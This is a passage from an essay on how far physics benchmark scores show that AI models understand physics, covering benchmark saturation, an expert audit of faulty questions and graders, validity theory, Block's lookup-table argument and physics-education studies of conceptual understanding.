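An average near the maximum can also hide a weak subject. In an earlier round with 30 questions, OpenAI's o3-mini averaged about 96%, with 99% in both classical and quantum mechanics but 91% in electromagnetism. One electromagnetism question asked about a circuit that solvers could understand only from the diagram, and most of the early models got between 12% and 15% of its marks. The question was worth only 11 of the exam's 297 marks, so a model that did that badly on it could still score about 97% overall.

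The later set of 18 questions left out this circuit question, so part of the apparent improvement in electromagnetism comes from the change of questions. The team also gave newer models an image version of the circuit, and Gemini 3 Pro got full marks, which suggests that the earlier failures had more to do with reading the circuit than with the physics of currents.

Similarly, if ten questions on GPQA Diamond depended on one topic, a model could get all ten wrong and still score 95%. Even a separate physics score would be imprecise, because a score of 95% on the 86 physics questions has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

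A model with a high average score may also be unreliable on long calculations. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, makes independent mistakes and never corrects them, it will complete a 20-step calculation correctly only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, this rises to 82%. A GPQA question usually takes several steps, so a GPQA score isn't a per-step success rate, and a model that checks its work can do better than these figures suggest. But the difference between 95% and 99% matters a lot in long calculations, and on GPQA Diamond it amounts to only about eight questions.

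A score of 95% could mean that a model always fails the same 5% of questions, perhaps because it lacks some piece of knowledge, or that it fails every question one time in 20. Repeated attempts distinguish the two cases. The model's pass@4, the share of questions it answers correctly at least once in four attempts, would stay at 95% in the first case and be almost 100% in the second.

Despite both kinds of weakness, people describe a model as having mastered the subject once it has "solved" the test. In Epoch AI's podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host describes how people go from a high GPQA Diamond score to the claim that a model can do PhD-level science. Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, replies with the narrower claim that models scoring well on GPQA Diamond can also answer similar questions. The score is good evidence for that, apart from possible contamination.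 The claim about science as a whole needs evidence that the test is a valid measure of scientific ability, which statistical precision can't provide.

### When the scores stop rising

Models can keep improving even when their scores level off near 100%. Halving a model's errors raises its score by 25 points if it started at 50%, but by only 2.5 points if it started at 95%. On GPQA Diamond, 2.5 points is about five questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

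Models can also improve in ways that accuracy doesn't measure. In Vals AI's table, GPT-5.2 and the newer GPT-5.6 Luna both scored 91.67%, but Luna used less than half as many tokens per question and took under a third of the time. OpenAI charges less than a tenth as much for each token Luna writes. Meanwhile, scores on harder tests kept rising. In May 2026, Epoch AI called GPQA "clearly saturated" but noted that Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached 80% on a test of how well models keep track of very long texts, where earlier models had scored below 40%.

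Burnham dates GPQA's saturation to the winter of 2025, about two years after its release, which he considers a long time for a benchmark to last. Vals AI has retired its GPQA Diamond leaderboard but keeps it online, while Artificial Analysis still adds new models to its own. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers decide in advance when they will revise, extend or retire a benchmark. This would help because companies have little reason to give up a test on which their models score well.

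Epoch AI suggests that replacement benchmarks give up at least one feature of the traditional format, for instance by using problems that no human expert has solved or by adding images. In an informal trial, its staff photographed the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%.

Retired tests still have some use. GPQA Diamond scores in Vals AI's table range from 27% to 95%, so the test can easily separate a weak model from a strong one, even though it can't rank the strongest. A developer of a small, cheap model can still learn a good deal from whether it scores 60% or 90%.

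## Low scores caused by faulty questions and graders

Models had little room left to improve on GPQA Diamond, but they still seemed to do badly on harder physics tests. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics and 32.3% on CritPt, a test of research-level physics introduced in *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Young et al., 2025). Newer models hardly improved on the CritPt score. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did no better. The highest score that Artificial Analysis lists for the original test is 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2.

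In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues, a team mostly at Yale University that included Sous, published an expert audit of six physics benchmarks. They concluded that most of the marks models lost were due to faulty questions, wrong reference answers and graders that rejected correct replies. If they are right, these scores are weaker evidence than they appear that models are weak at advanced physics.

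### How the audit worked

Besides UGPhysics, PHYBench, HLE-Physics and CritPt, the audit covered PRISM-Physics and CMT-Benchmark. PRISM-Physics has 1,401 advanced problems, and CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions by researchers in condensed-matter theory, which deals with solids, liquids and similar materials. The team left out questions that depend on images. It used random samples of 100 questions each from UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics, and the 100 PHYBench questions that have public answers.

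On every test except CritPt and CMT-Benchmark, the audit covered only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. The model attempted 502 questions, up to five times each on HLE-Physics and PHYBench and once each on UGPhysics and PRISM-Physics. The original graders accepted an answer to 252 of them and rejected every answer to the other 250. Physics PhD students then reviewed the 250 failures, working in their own areas of expertise. They gave each case one of three labels:

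- A *model error* means that the question and reference answer are sound and the model's answer is wrong.
- A *grader error* means that the question and reference answer are sound and the model's answer is right, but the grader rejected it.
- A *benchmark error* means that the question or its reference answer is faulty, whatever the model wrote.

A specialist in the relevant subfield checked each CMT-Benchmark question and 56 of the 70 CritPt challenges, whether or not the model had failed them. The team did not have enough specialists to check the other 14 challenges. Reviewers repaired faulty questions on these two tests where they could, while the team removed faulty questions from the other four tests.

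| Benchmark | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% |
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% |
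| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% |

The team counted 308 errors, of which 194 were in the benchmarks, 95 were made by graders and 19 by the model. Not all of them lowered the model's score, because some of its answers to faulty questions on CMT-Benchmark and CritPt had been marked correct. On CMT-Benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol got about 30 of the 50 questions right before the corrections, but reviewers found only 20 of the 50 sound, so it must have matched the reference answer on at least about ten faulty questions.

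Of the 250 rejected questions, reviewers attributed 143 to errors in the benchmarks, 95 to errors by graders and only 12 to errors by the model. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) led with the last figure.

The model still failed at least three of its four attempts on 45 of the 462 questions in the corrected sets. Agents built on GPT models did not fully solve any of the open physics problems the team tried.

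### Correct answers marked wrong

In one PHYBench question, three identical balls sit on a smooth surface with a rope tied around them at the height of their centres, and a fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension in the rope. GPT-5.6 Sol answered P/(3√6), while the reference answer is √6P/18. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's fraction by √6 gives √6P/(3 × 6), so the two answers are the same. PHYBench's grading program is supposed to recognise rearranged formulas, but it gave this answer zero, even on its partial-credit scale.

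Grader errors account for 40 of the 56 PHYBench rejections and also distorted the comparison between models. Before the audit, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 46.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 26.5% on the same 100 questions. After the team removed the faulty questions and switched to a language model as grader, both scored about 90%. The original 20-point gap was probably due more to how each model writes its formulas than to a difference in their understanding of physics.

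PRISM-Physics used an even stricter grading program. One of its problems is about a diver who falls 10 metres and then slows down in the water. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote that the fall takes "≈ 1.43" seconds where the reference solution had "= 1.43", and wrote the equation of motion in terms of speed instead of depth. Its results otherwise matched the reference solution, but it got no marks. Of the 74 questions the model failed, reviewers blamed the grader for 48 and the model for none.

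Only three of the 22 rejections on UGPhysics were grader errors, probably because the benchmark includes a second check by a language model. The team used a newer model for this check than the original one.

Developers can easily miss that a grader is rejecting correct answers, because the question and the reference answer may both look fine. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a grader that accepts "4" but not "$4.00", and notes that finding such faults requires reading models' replies as well as the questions and answer keys.

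### Questions with missing information or wrong answers

CritPt's challenge 44 concerns the Kitaev honeycomb model, in which quantum magnets called spins sit on a honeycomb grid and interact with their neighbours. The task is to find the lowest possible energy to three decimal places when every interaction has strength 1. Physicists commonly write spins using either Pauli matrices, σ, or spin operators, S, which are half as large (S = σ/2). Each interaction multiplies two spins together, so using spin operators gives a quarter of the energy. The question didn't specify which convention to use, so it had two defensible answers. The reviewer fixed it by writing out the full energy formula.

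Other questions had a clear meaning but a wrong reference answer. One HLE-Physics question gives some of the angles between four stars, as two observers see them, and asks for (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄). A cosine is never greater than 1, so this fraction can't be negative, yet the reference answer was −√2. According to the reviewer, the algebra in the reference solution was right but the final arithmetic was wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol gave the correct answer, 2 − √2.

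Some questions could not be answered. A PRISM-Physics question asks how long an electron takes to travel from its source to a detector and offers three times to choose from, but gives no distance or speed. GPT-5.6 Sol replied that the information was insufficient. The grader marked this wrong because the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

### Why hard tests collect faulty questions

Developers who want a hard test may try each submitted question on existing models and keep only those the models get wrong. This removes easy questions, but it also selects for faulty ones, because a model that answers correctly will usually be marked wrong if the reference answer is wrong.

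Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions, of which 100 (5%) are faulty, and the filter keeps only the questions that models fail. If models fail 95 of the faulty questions and 380 (20%) of the 1,900 sound ones, the finished test has 475 questions, and 20% of them are faulty.

Suppose the developers repeat the process with better models, which solve 95% of the sound questions. These models fail only 95 sound questions but still fail 95 faulty ones, so half of the finished test is faulty. With models that solve 99% of the sound questions, the faulty share would be 83%, even though the contributors are equally careful in all three cases.

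The model's failures in the audit's UGPhysics results were also concentrated on faulty questions. Reviewers found faults in 18 of 100 randomly sampled questions, and those 18 were among the 22 that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed. On any fixed test, faulty questions make up a growing share of failures as models improve, because models get better at answering sound questions but mostly not faulty ones. A strong model's few remaining failures are therefore poor evidence of its weaknesses until someone has checked the questions.

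At least 43% of the text-only questions in HLE-Physics were faulty. Tech Jacks Solutions reports that Epoch AI had to correct or remove about 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics benchmark. Another possible cause, besides filtering, is that few people can check questions from a narrow specialty, so mistakes in them are more likely to go unnoticed.

### Can we trust the corrected HLE-Physics score?

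GPT-5.6 Sol's score on HLE-Physics rose by 31 percentage points after an audit removed 86 of the 202 questions. The model's average number of correct answers fell slightly, from 95.5 of the original 202 questions to 91.25 of the remaining 116. The rise therefore came from removing questions, and the new score's reliability depends on whether those removals were justified.

The review process had some weaknesses. Reviewers saw the model's answer and a preliminary AI-written review along with the question and reference solution, and either could have biased them in the model's favour. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected questions on HLE-Physics, PHYBench, PRISM-Physics and UGPhysics, and they chose the same label only 71% of the time. A third review settled the 56 disagreements.

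In 34 of these 56 disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question or its reference answer and the other blamed the grader. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases. Even if the model was at fault in all 22, in addition to the 12 errors in the final count, it would be responsible for at most 34 of the 250 rejections, or 14%.

Of those 22 cases, 13 were in HLE-Physics. If all 13 were sound questions that the model always fails, its corrected score would drop from 78.7% to about 71%, still far above 47.3%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the same AI-written review could have misled both reviewers who read it.

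Some labels also depend on how one reads the question. A UGPhysics problem asks whether a particle on a spring, moving against a resistive force, could ever return to its equilibrium position sooner if the resistance were below a certain critical amount. The reference answer is no. GPT-5.6 Sol answered yes, because a particle with less resistance can reach that position sooner, although it then overshoots. The reviewer accepted the model's answer because the question doesn't rule out overshooting. A teacher who had meant "come to rest" might have called the answer a model error.

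The removals probably favour GPT-5.6 Sol over other models as well. Nobody reviewed the 252 questions it had passed, so a faulty question stayed in the test if GPT-5.6 Sol happened to match the reference answer, even if other models didn't. Before the audit, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% on HLE-Physics and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%. Afterwards, GPT-5.6 Sol led by three points.

A team at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam more cautiously in *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They approved 641 as they stood, revised 1,170 and labelled the other 689 uncertain. They were unsure about most of the problem statements in the physics questions that did not pass the first check. The Yale reviewers had no "uncertain" label, so some of their 86 benchmark errors may be questions on which experts would disagree.

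Zhai and colleagues also kept the revised questions in the test, so they could compare scores on the same items. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14.4% to 52.5% on questions whose wording or reference answer they had changed, with some of the largest gains in physics. Over the full text-only set, it rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. This supports the Yale finding that faults had lowered the physics scores considerably. But GPT-5.2, which is older than GPT-5.6 Sol, still failed almost half of the revised questions, so correcting a test doesn't automatically bring scores close to 100%.

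### Repairing questions instead of removing them

CMT-Benchmark allows a fairer comparison than HLE-Physics because reviewers repaired 29 of the 30 faulty questions and removed only one, and the team used the same grader before and after the corrections. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Repairs can make a question easier, however, by spelling out something that a solver should have known. One CMT-Benchmark question includes the statement that the correlation between two spins in a magnetic field vanishes as the distance between them grows. This is strictly false, because the field makes all the spins lean the same way. The reviewer reworded the statement to refer only to the correlation left after subtracting this shared lean. The new wording would help a solver who had overlooked the distinction, but GPT-5.6 Sol had already rejected the original statement.

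In *SciCode-Verified*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on SciCode, a set of research coding problems from physics and other sciences. They found 263 faults in 65 problems, and 192 of those faults could cause the tests to reject a correct program. One test required agreement to within one part in 10¹⁵, which is finer than ordinary computer arithmetic can represent, so every correct program failed. Another test checked a simulation that uses random numbers, and a program could pass only if it used one particular sequence of them. The team changed this test to check whether the simulation's average energy was close to the known value for helium.

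Each SciCode problem has several steps, and a model gets credit for the problem only if its code passes the tests for all of them. The 192 faults affected 54% of the steps but 91% of the problems. Hu and colleagues dropped one problem that they couldn't repair, corrected the faults in the rest, and ran the models again on the same 64 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 58.2% to 98.3% of steps and from 23.4% to 92.2% of whole problems. ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had solved the most whole problems on the original test but came sixth on the corrected one.

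Hu and colleagues also looked for tests that were too lenient and found only eight. Where the Yale team reviewed only rejected answers, it would have missed any wrong answers that the graders had accepted. The SciCode result suggests that wrongful acceptances are much rarer than wrongful rejections. But it is weak evidence for physics benchmarks, because running code against a test is very different from asking a language model to compare two formulas. The SciCode reviewers were all authors of the study, so nobody outside it has checked the corrections.

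### What changed on CritPt

CritPt had the largest rise of the three expert-written tests, from 32.3% to 87.5%, but the two scores come from very different evaluations. For the first, Artificial Analysis ran GPT-5.6 Sol five times on each of the 70 challenges, without agent software, and the benchmark developers' server graded the answers. For the second, Ansari and colleagues ran the model four times on each of 54 challenges and let it use tools. A language model graded the answers against reference answers that the reviewers had worked out themselves, because the official ones are private.

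Repairing the questions accounts for little of the rise. Repairing 19 challenges and removing two added only five points to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had already scored 82.6% on the 56 audited challenges with their original wording. Reviewers considered 35 of the 56 sound and 21 faulty. Even if the model solved all the sound ones, it must also have given the accepted answer to about 11 of the faulty ones, perhaps by guessing which convention the author had in mind.

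The choice of challenges can't explain most of the rise either. A score of 32.3% on 70 challenges means solving about 23. Even if all 23 were among the 56 audited challenges, the model would have scored about 40% on that set, less than half its audited score. Tools may explain part of the remaining gap, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had none in the audit, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the reference answers and the grading.

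This means that either the official system rejects many correct answers or the Yale reviewers accepted many wrong ones. Their procedure was better on CritPt than on HLE-Physics because they worked out their own solutions before comparing them with the model's. However, each challenge had only one reviewer, who could use AI tools. If a reviewer's AI tool and the tested model made the same mistake, a wrong answer could have become the reference.

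The weaker models' scores suggest that the new grading wasn't simply lenient. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, scored only 28.2% on the corrected challenges.

A separate set of corrections led to a similar result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that experts corrected 31 of CritPt's 71 problem statements because of ambiguities, missing information or typos. Ansari and colleagues report that the model scored 88.4% on the corrected version. Anthropic has a commercial interest in high scores, and it used another of its own models as the grader. Still, the two teams worked separately, and both found faults in roughly 40% of the statements they checked and measured scores in the high eighties. I'd be surprised if reviewer mistakes alone produced that agreement.

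CritPt's developers have released a revised dataset, CritPt v2, but it is unclear whether these audits prompted the revision. Artificial Analysis reports scores on the new version separately and still publishes the low scores on the original test.

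## From a test score to a claim about competence

After the Yale team's corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between about 79% and 95% on all six physics tests. Many people would conclude from such scores that the model understands physics. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. The answers that the grader marked right are right.
2. The model reached them by using the ability that the developers of the test wanted to measure.
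3. The questions represent physics as a whole.
4. The ability carries over to tasks that aren't on the test.

Therefore, the model understands physics.

If one of these premises is false, the model may still understand physics, but its score is no longer good evidence that it does. Narrower conclusions need less support. For example, someone who only wants homework help needs to know that the answers are right and that the homework resembles the test.

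### Validity belongs to the interpretation

Psychologists and education researchers have studied this kind of inference for decades under the name *validity*, because they also test abilities that they can't observe directly. On the usual account, validity is a property of the conclusions someone draws from the scores, not of the test itself. *Living in a Post Validity World* (2021) quotes the professional standards for educational and psychological testing, which define validity as how far evidence and theory support a given interpretation of the scores for a given use. The same GPQA Diamond score can therefore be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another.

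Messick (1990) adds in *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* that validity is a matter of degree and that new findings can raise or lower it. For example, the audits of CritPt weakened the case for reading its low scores as a sign that models are weak at physics.

*The concept of validity*, by Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, argues for a simpler definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. This definition raises a problem for claims about understanding, since nobody has shown that models have a single attribute, "understanding of physics", that could cause their scores.

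*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies the testing theorist Michael Kane's approach to AI. Kane treats validity as an argument from the score to the conclusion, in which each step needs its own support. The paper also describes two common ways for a test to go wrong. A test can leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, as UGPhysics does by omitting explanation problems. Its scores can also be affected by something irrelevant, such as how a model wrote its formulas on PHYBench.

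Few benchmark developers support every step from a test score to a claim about competence. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions covered ideas on which experts disagree. Only 53% offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its developers said it did, and 16% used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. The review stops at 2024, before UGPhysics, PHYBench and CritPt came out. Also, when two experts coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately well.

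### Are the answers right?

Audits of physics benchmarks have mostly looked for right answers that a grader rejected. For a score near the maximum, wrong answers that a grader accepted matter more. A grader can accept a wrong answer when it ignores powers of ten, as the UGPhysics program does, or when the reference answer is faulty and the model happens to match it.

Such mistakes seem to be rare, judging by the SciCode audit. Experts could check this for physics fairly easily by examining a random sample of accepted answers without knowing which model wrote them. If they checked 100 and found no mistakes, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the accepted answers were wrong.

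### What produced the answers?

*Performance* is how well a solver does on a particular occasion, and *competence* is the ability behind it. A solver can perform well without the competence, for example by recalling a leaked answer or by using wrong physics that happens to give the right number, as in the problem of the block on a movable wedge.

A solver can also fail despite having the ability. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, gives the example of a paralysed person, who keeps the capacity to reply sensibly but can't use it. A limit on reply length or an unfamiliar answer format can have a similar effect on a model. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, saw signs of the format problem when they compared their own results with an older dataset. On four benchmarks that required a short answer in an exact form, the models ranked quite differently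 in the two datasets, probably because the older project's prompts included worked examples that showed the models what form to use. On the other ten benchmarks compared, the rankings mostly agreed. Only three models appeared in both datasets, so this is weak evidence about how often the problem occurs.

The claim that physical ability produced the answers is hard to support, mainly because most graders check only the final result and not how the model reached it. Ni and colleagues list this omission among the three main problems of current benchmarks. One can reply that a shortcut rarely works on many different questions. For instance, a solver who always ignored part of the set-up would have got most of Prabhudesai and colleagues' simulated problems wrong.

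That reply fails if one shortcut works across most of a test. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, a model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must say who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests. A physics exam might similarly measure mathematical skill more than physical insight.

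Researchers can look for such problems by reading a model's working, or by altering a question so that the shortcut and the sound method lead to different answers. Bean and colleagues also recommend testing the other skills separately. If a model could do all the algebra in a physics test but failed when it had to set up the equations itself, its mathematical skill alone would not explain a high score.

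### Do the questions represent physics?

A benchmark is a small sample of all the questions its developers could have used, and they often choose the ones that are easiest to get. In the review by Bean and colleagues, 12% of benchmarks relied entirely on readily available material, and another 27% relied on it in part. Only 17% used any random sampling.

Exam questions also follow conventions developed for testing people. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score is little evidence of how a model handles awkward numbers. Similarly, the PHYBench problem about three hanging balls specifies light strings that don't stretch, so the author has already decided what to neglect. A physicist working with a real cable has to make that decision, and no number of such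 problems would test it.

A benchmark can include questions of widely varying difficulty and still test few of the tasks physicists do. The range of difficulty, from undergraduate exercises to calculations that take a specialist a day, is some reason to trust benchmark scores, as is the fact that universities rely on exams with the same gaps. A better sample would start from a list of what physicists do, including estimating, explaining, finding errors and interpreting data, and draw questions at random from each part of the list. This would reveal the weakness of a model that scored 95% overall but 40% on estimation.

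### Why exams reveal more about people

Universities can test a small part of what a student knows and reasonably infer some of the rest, because people who do well in an exam usually have other abilities too. Students have limited memory and a few months to prepare, so learning the main ideas is often easier than memorising hundreds of solutions. They have probably also done laboratory work, talked about physics with other students and spent their lives pushing and dropping things.

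Inferring competence from a test score can fail for a machine. A person who can multiply two six-digit numbers mentally is probably good at other arithmetic problems too, including ones stated in words. A pocket calculator multiplies faster but can't read even the simplest word problem. Language models can do far more than calculators, but they can store much more text than a student and may have been trained on thousands of exam problems. Researchers therefore have to measure which abilities go together in models, instead of assuming the same pattern as in people.

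Some of these measurements are encouraging. When Luo and colleagues trained models on physics problems, the models' scores in chemistry and biology rose too. Desai and colleagues looked for such links on a larger scale by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They ranked the models on each benchmark and compared the rankings for each pair of benchmarks. The rankings from a reasoning test and a knowledge test were often as similar as those from two tests of the same kind, which would be unexpected if reasoning and knowledge were separate abilities in models. When they predicted whether a model would get individual questions right, using one overall ability score per model worked almost as well as using a separate score for each benchmark.

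A model that does well on one kind of test tends to do well on another, which supports the claim that abilities carry over but makes it harder to tell what either test measures. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that if scores on one mathematics test were no more closely related to scores on a second mathematics test than to scores on history trivia, there would be no evidence for a distinct mathematical ability, even in a model that solves mathematical problems. A high physics score could likewise reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

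Desai and colleagues compared tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests). They found that a shared answer format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests with open-ended replies graded by a language model mostly grouped together, separately from the other tests. A model's score on closed-ended physics questions may therefore be a better guide to its scores on other closed-ended tests than to how well it explains physics.

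Correlations of this kind have limits. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and a large model usually beats a small one at almost everything, which can hide differences between models of similar strength. The method also requires scores to differ between models, so Desai and colleagues excluded four saturated benchmarks. If every leading model scores about 95% on a physics exam, the exam can't help predict which of them will be best at designing an experiment, so that ability has to be tested directly.

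*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) proposes a more demanding approach, in which researchers set out how an ability relates to other abilities and test those relations before crediting a model with it. For example, under Newton's third law, two objects always exert equal and opposite forces on each other. A model that grasps this law should be able to calculate the forces in a collision, explain why a lorry and a small car push on each other equally hard, and find the mistake in a solution that breaks the law. If it could do only the calculation, the claim that it grasps the law would lose much of its support.

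### A machine that looks up every answer

Whether the source of an answer matters is an old question in philosophy. It arose in debates about the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 1981, Ned Block described an imaginary machine that would pass. Its programmers list every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. They might base those replies on what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a message, the machine finds a conversation on the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line.

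The machine can give a sensible reply to anything the judge types, yet Block concludes that it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers did all the thinking. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are not evidence that he is good at chess.

A physics version would be a table of correct solutions to every physics question that fits on a page. It would answer questions correctly in every part of the subject, including new written questions. Only the premise about the source of the answers would be false. Anyone who denies that this machine understands physics must therefore think that understanding depends partly on how the answers are produced.

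McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts that the case is so clear. Programmers wouldn't have to write the table by hand, because if someone had a program that worked like a human mind, software could automatically convert it into a table that gave the same replies. McDermott argues that we should grant the table whatever mental states we would grant the original program.

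A student who has crammed past papers is a more realistic case. Suppose she has learned which equations to write for each common type of problem, but not why they apply. Unlike the table, she works out her answers and can handle new numbers. But she can't explain how a hanging ball can already be accelerating while it is still at rest, and she is lost when a problem fits none of the types she has practised. Her exam mark is good evidence that she can solve standard problems, but it is a misleading measure of her physics in general because the exam leaves out the tasks she would fail.

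### Can new questions rule out lookup?

No one could build Block's machine. He roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible hour-long conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) calculates how long a conversation such a machine could cover. At 200 words a minute and about 5 bits of information per word, each extra second multiplies the number of possible conversations by about 100,000. A machine that stored one bit in every Planck volume, an extremely small unit of space, could cover only about 27 seconds. At a more realistic storage density, a machine with a radius of one mile could cover less than six seconds.

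Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence is nothing more than the capacity to give sensible replies. That is a fair defence of his argument, but anyone interpreting a benchmark score wants to know about a real model, and physical limits matter for real models.

These limits don't rule out a table of existing exam questions, which would fit easily on a phone. Ruling that out requires new questions, and *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) shows how quickly the evidence builds up. Suppose a solver could answer only half of all such questions correctly. The chance that it would get more than 75% of k randomly chosen questions right is less than e^(−k/16). For 100 questions, that bound is about one in 500. For 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, it is about one in 240,000.

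A test score can be used to estimate a model's competence across physics only if the test problems could come from any part of physics. New olympiad problems cover only the standard syllabus, so even near-perfect scores on them are no evidence about tasks that never appear in an olympiad.

A model could also answer new questions the way a crammed student does, by applying memorised methods. A few hundred might be enough for most of a syllabus. Detecting this requires problems that look familiar but need a different method, or that combine ideas in a way no textbook does. Unpublished research calculations are one source of such problems. If a model kept solving them, it would be hard to say how its collection of methods differed from what a physicist knows.

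### Is understanding anything more than success?

Shieber contrasts two views of intelligence. In the first, intelligence is like a cold. Coughing is only a symptom, and a child who wants to stay home can fake it. In the second, intelligence is like being fluent in Italian. If someone has talked with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it makes no sense to say he is only pretending to be fluent.

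If understanding physics consists of performing well, as fluency in a language does, then a model that could calculate, explain, predict and cope with any new situation would understand physics. Shortcuts would matter only because they eventually fail. An exam score would still be far from proof, because an exam tests only a small part of that ability. If understanding is instead an underlying cause of good performance, as a cold is the cause of its symptoms, even complete success would leave some doubt, and researchers would also need evidence about the processes inside the model.

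That evidence would have to show more than a difference from human thinking. Block imagines Martians who behave just as we do but whose minds work differently, and he thinks it would be prejudice to call them unintelligent. He objects that the lookup machine lacks the rich processing that intelligence requires, such as applying general principles to solve problems, though he admits he can't say exactly what this richness consists of.

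## What conceptual understanding of physics is

Physics teachers have long suspected that some students get the right answers without understanding the physics. Researchers in physics education have tested this by asking the same students to calculate and to explain, and by comparing beginners with experts. Any definition of understanding should account for their results.

### Good marks without understanding

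In *Confessions of a converted lecturer*, Mazur (2007) recalls that his introductory physics students at Harvard did well on problems he considered difficult. In 1990, after six years of teaching the course, he gave them a simple test of basic ideas about force. One student asked whether to answer according to what Mazur had taught or "by the way I think about these things". The class did hardly better on this test than on a midterm exam about rotation, which Mazur had thought far harder.

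To find out why, he began putting two questions on the same topic into one exam. In spring 1991 the topic was electric circuits. The conventional question showed a circuit with two batteries and three resistors, and asked for the current in one resistor and the voltage between two points. Solving it takes two simultaneous equations.

The conceptual question showed three identical light bulbs, A, B and C, in a single loop with a battery. Closing a switch gives the current a path around bulb C. Students had to say what happens to the brightness of the bulbs, the current through the battery, the voltages and the total power. Answering takes no equations. Bulb C goes out because the current bypasses it. The battery drives current through two bulbs instead of three, so the current rises, and A and B get brighter.

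Over 40% of the students believed that the current through the battery would stay the same and split in two at the junction. Slides from a later talk, *Confessions of a converted lecturer* (2012), give average marks of 6.9 out of 10 for the conventional question and 4.9 for the conceptual one. About 52% of students got similar marks on both, 39% did substantially worse on the conceptual question, and 9% did worse on the conventional one. Some students got full marks on the conventional question and zero on the conceptual one.

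Stricter marking of the conceptual question could explain part of the difference between the averages, but it wouldn't explain why so many students shared the same wrong belief about the battery. Mazur also saw the same pattern on many other pairs of questions that semester.

He then spent less class time on worked examples and more on short conceptual questions that students discussed with their neighbours. When he reused his 1985 final exam in 1991, the average mark was markedly higher. The two classes had different students, so the new teaching may not be the only reason. Still, spending less lecture time on calculation doesn't seem to have hurt the students' ability to calculate.

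More practice at calculation may do little to improve conceptual understanding. *Students do not overcome conceptual difficulties after solving 1000 traditional problems* (Kim and Pak, 2002) reports on Korean students who estimated that they had each solved between 300 and 2,900 textbook problems, about 1,500 on average. The students had little trouble with formulas and mathematics, but many still had well-known conceptual difficulties with basic mechanics. The number of problems a student had solved correlated little with conceptual understanding.

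Students probably can't remember accurately how many problems they have solved, and errors in their estimates would weaken any correlation. The study also can't show what the first 300 problems taught, because every student had solved at least that many. Even so, the study is a reason for caution about reinforcement learning on physics exercises, since long practice at such problems can leave basic misconceptions in place, at least in people.

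### How experts sort problems

Experts and beginners categorize physics problems differently, even before they write down any equations. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (1981), Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 mechanics problems from a standard textbook to eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics. Without using pencil or paper, each person grouped together the problems they would solve in similar ways.

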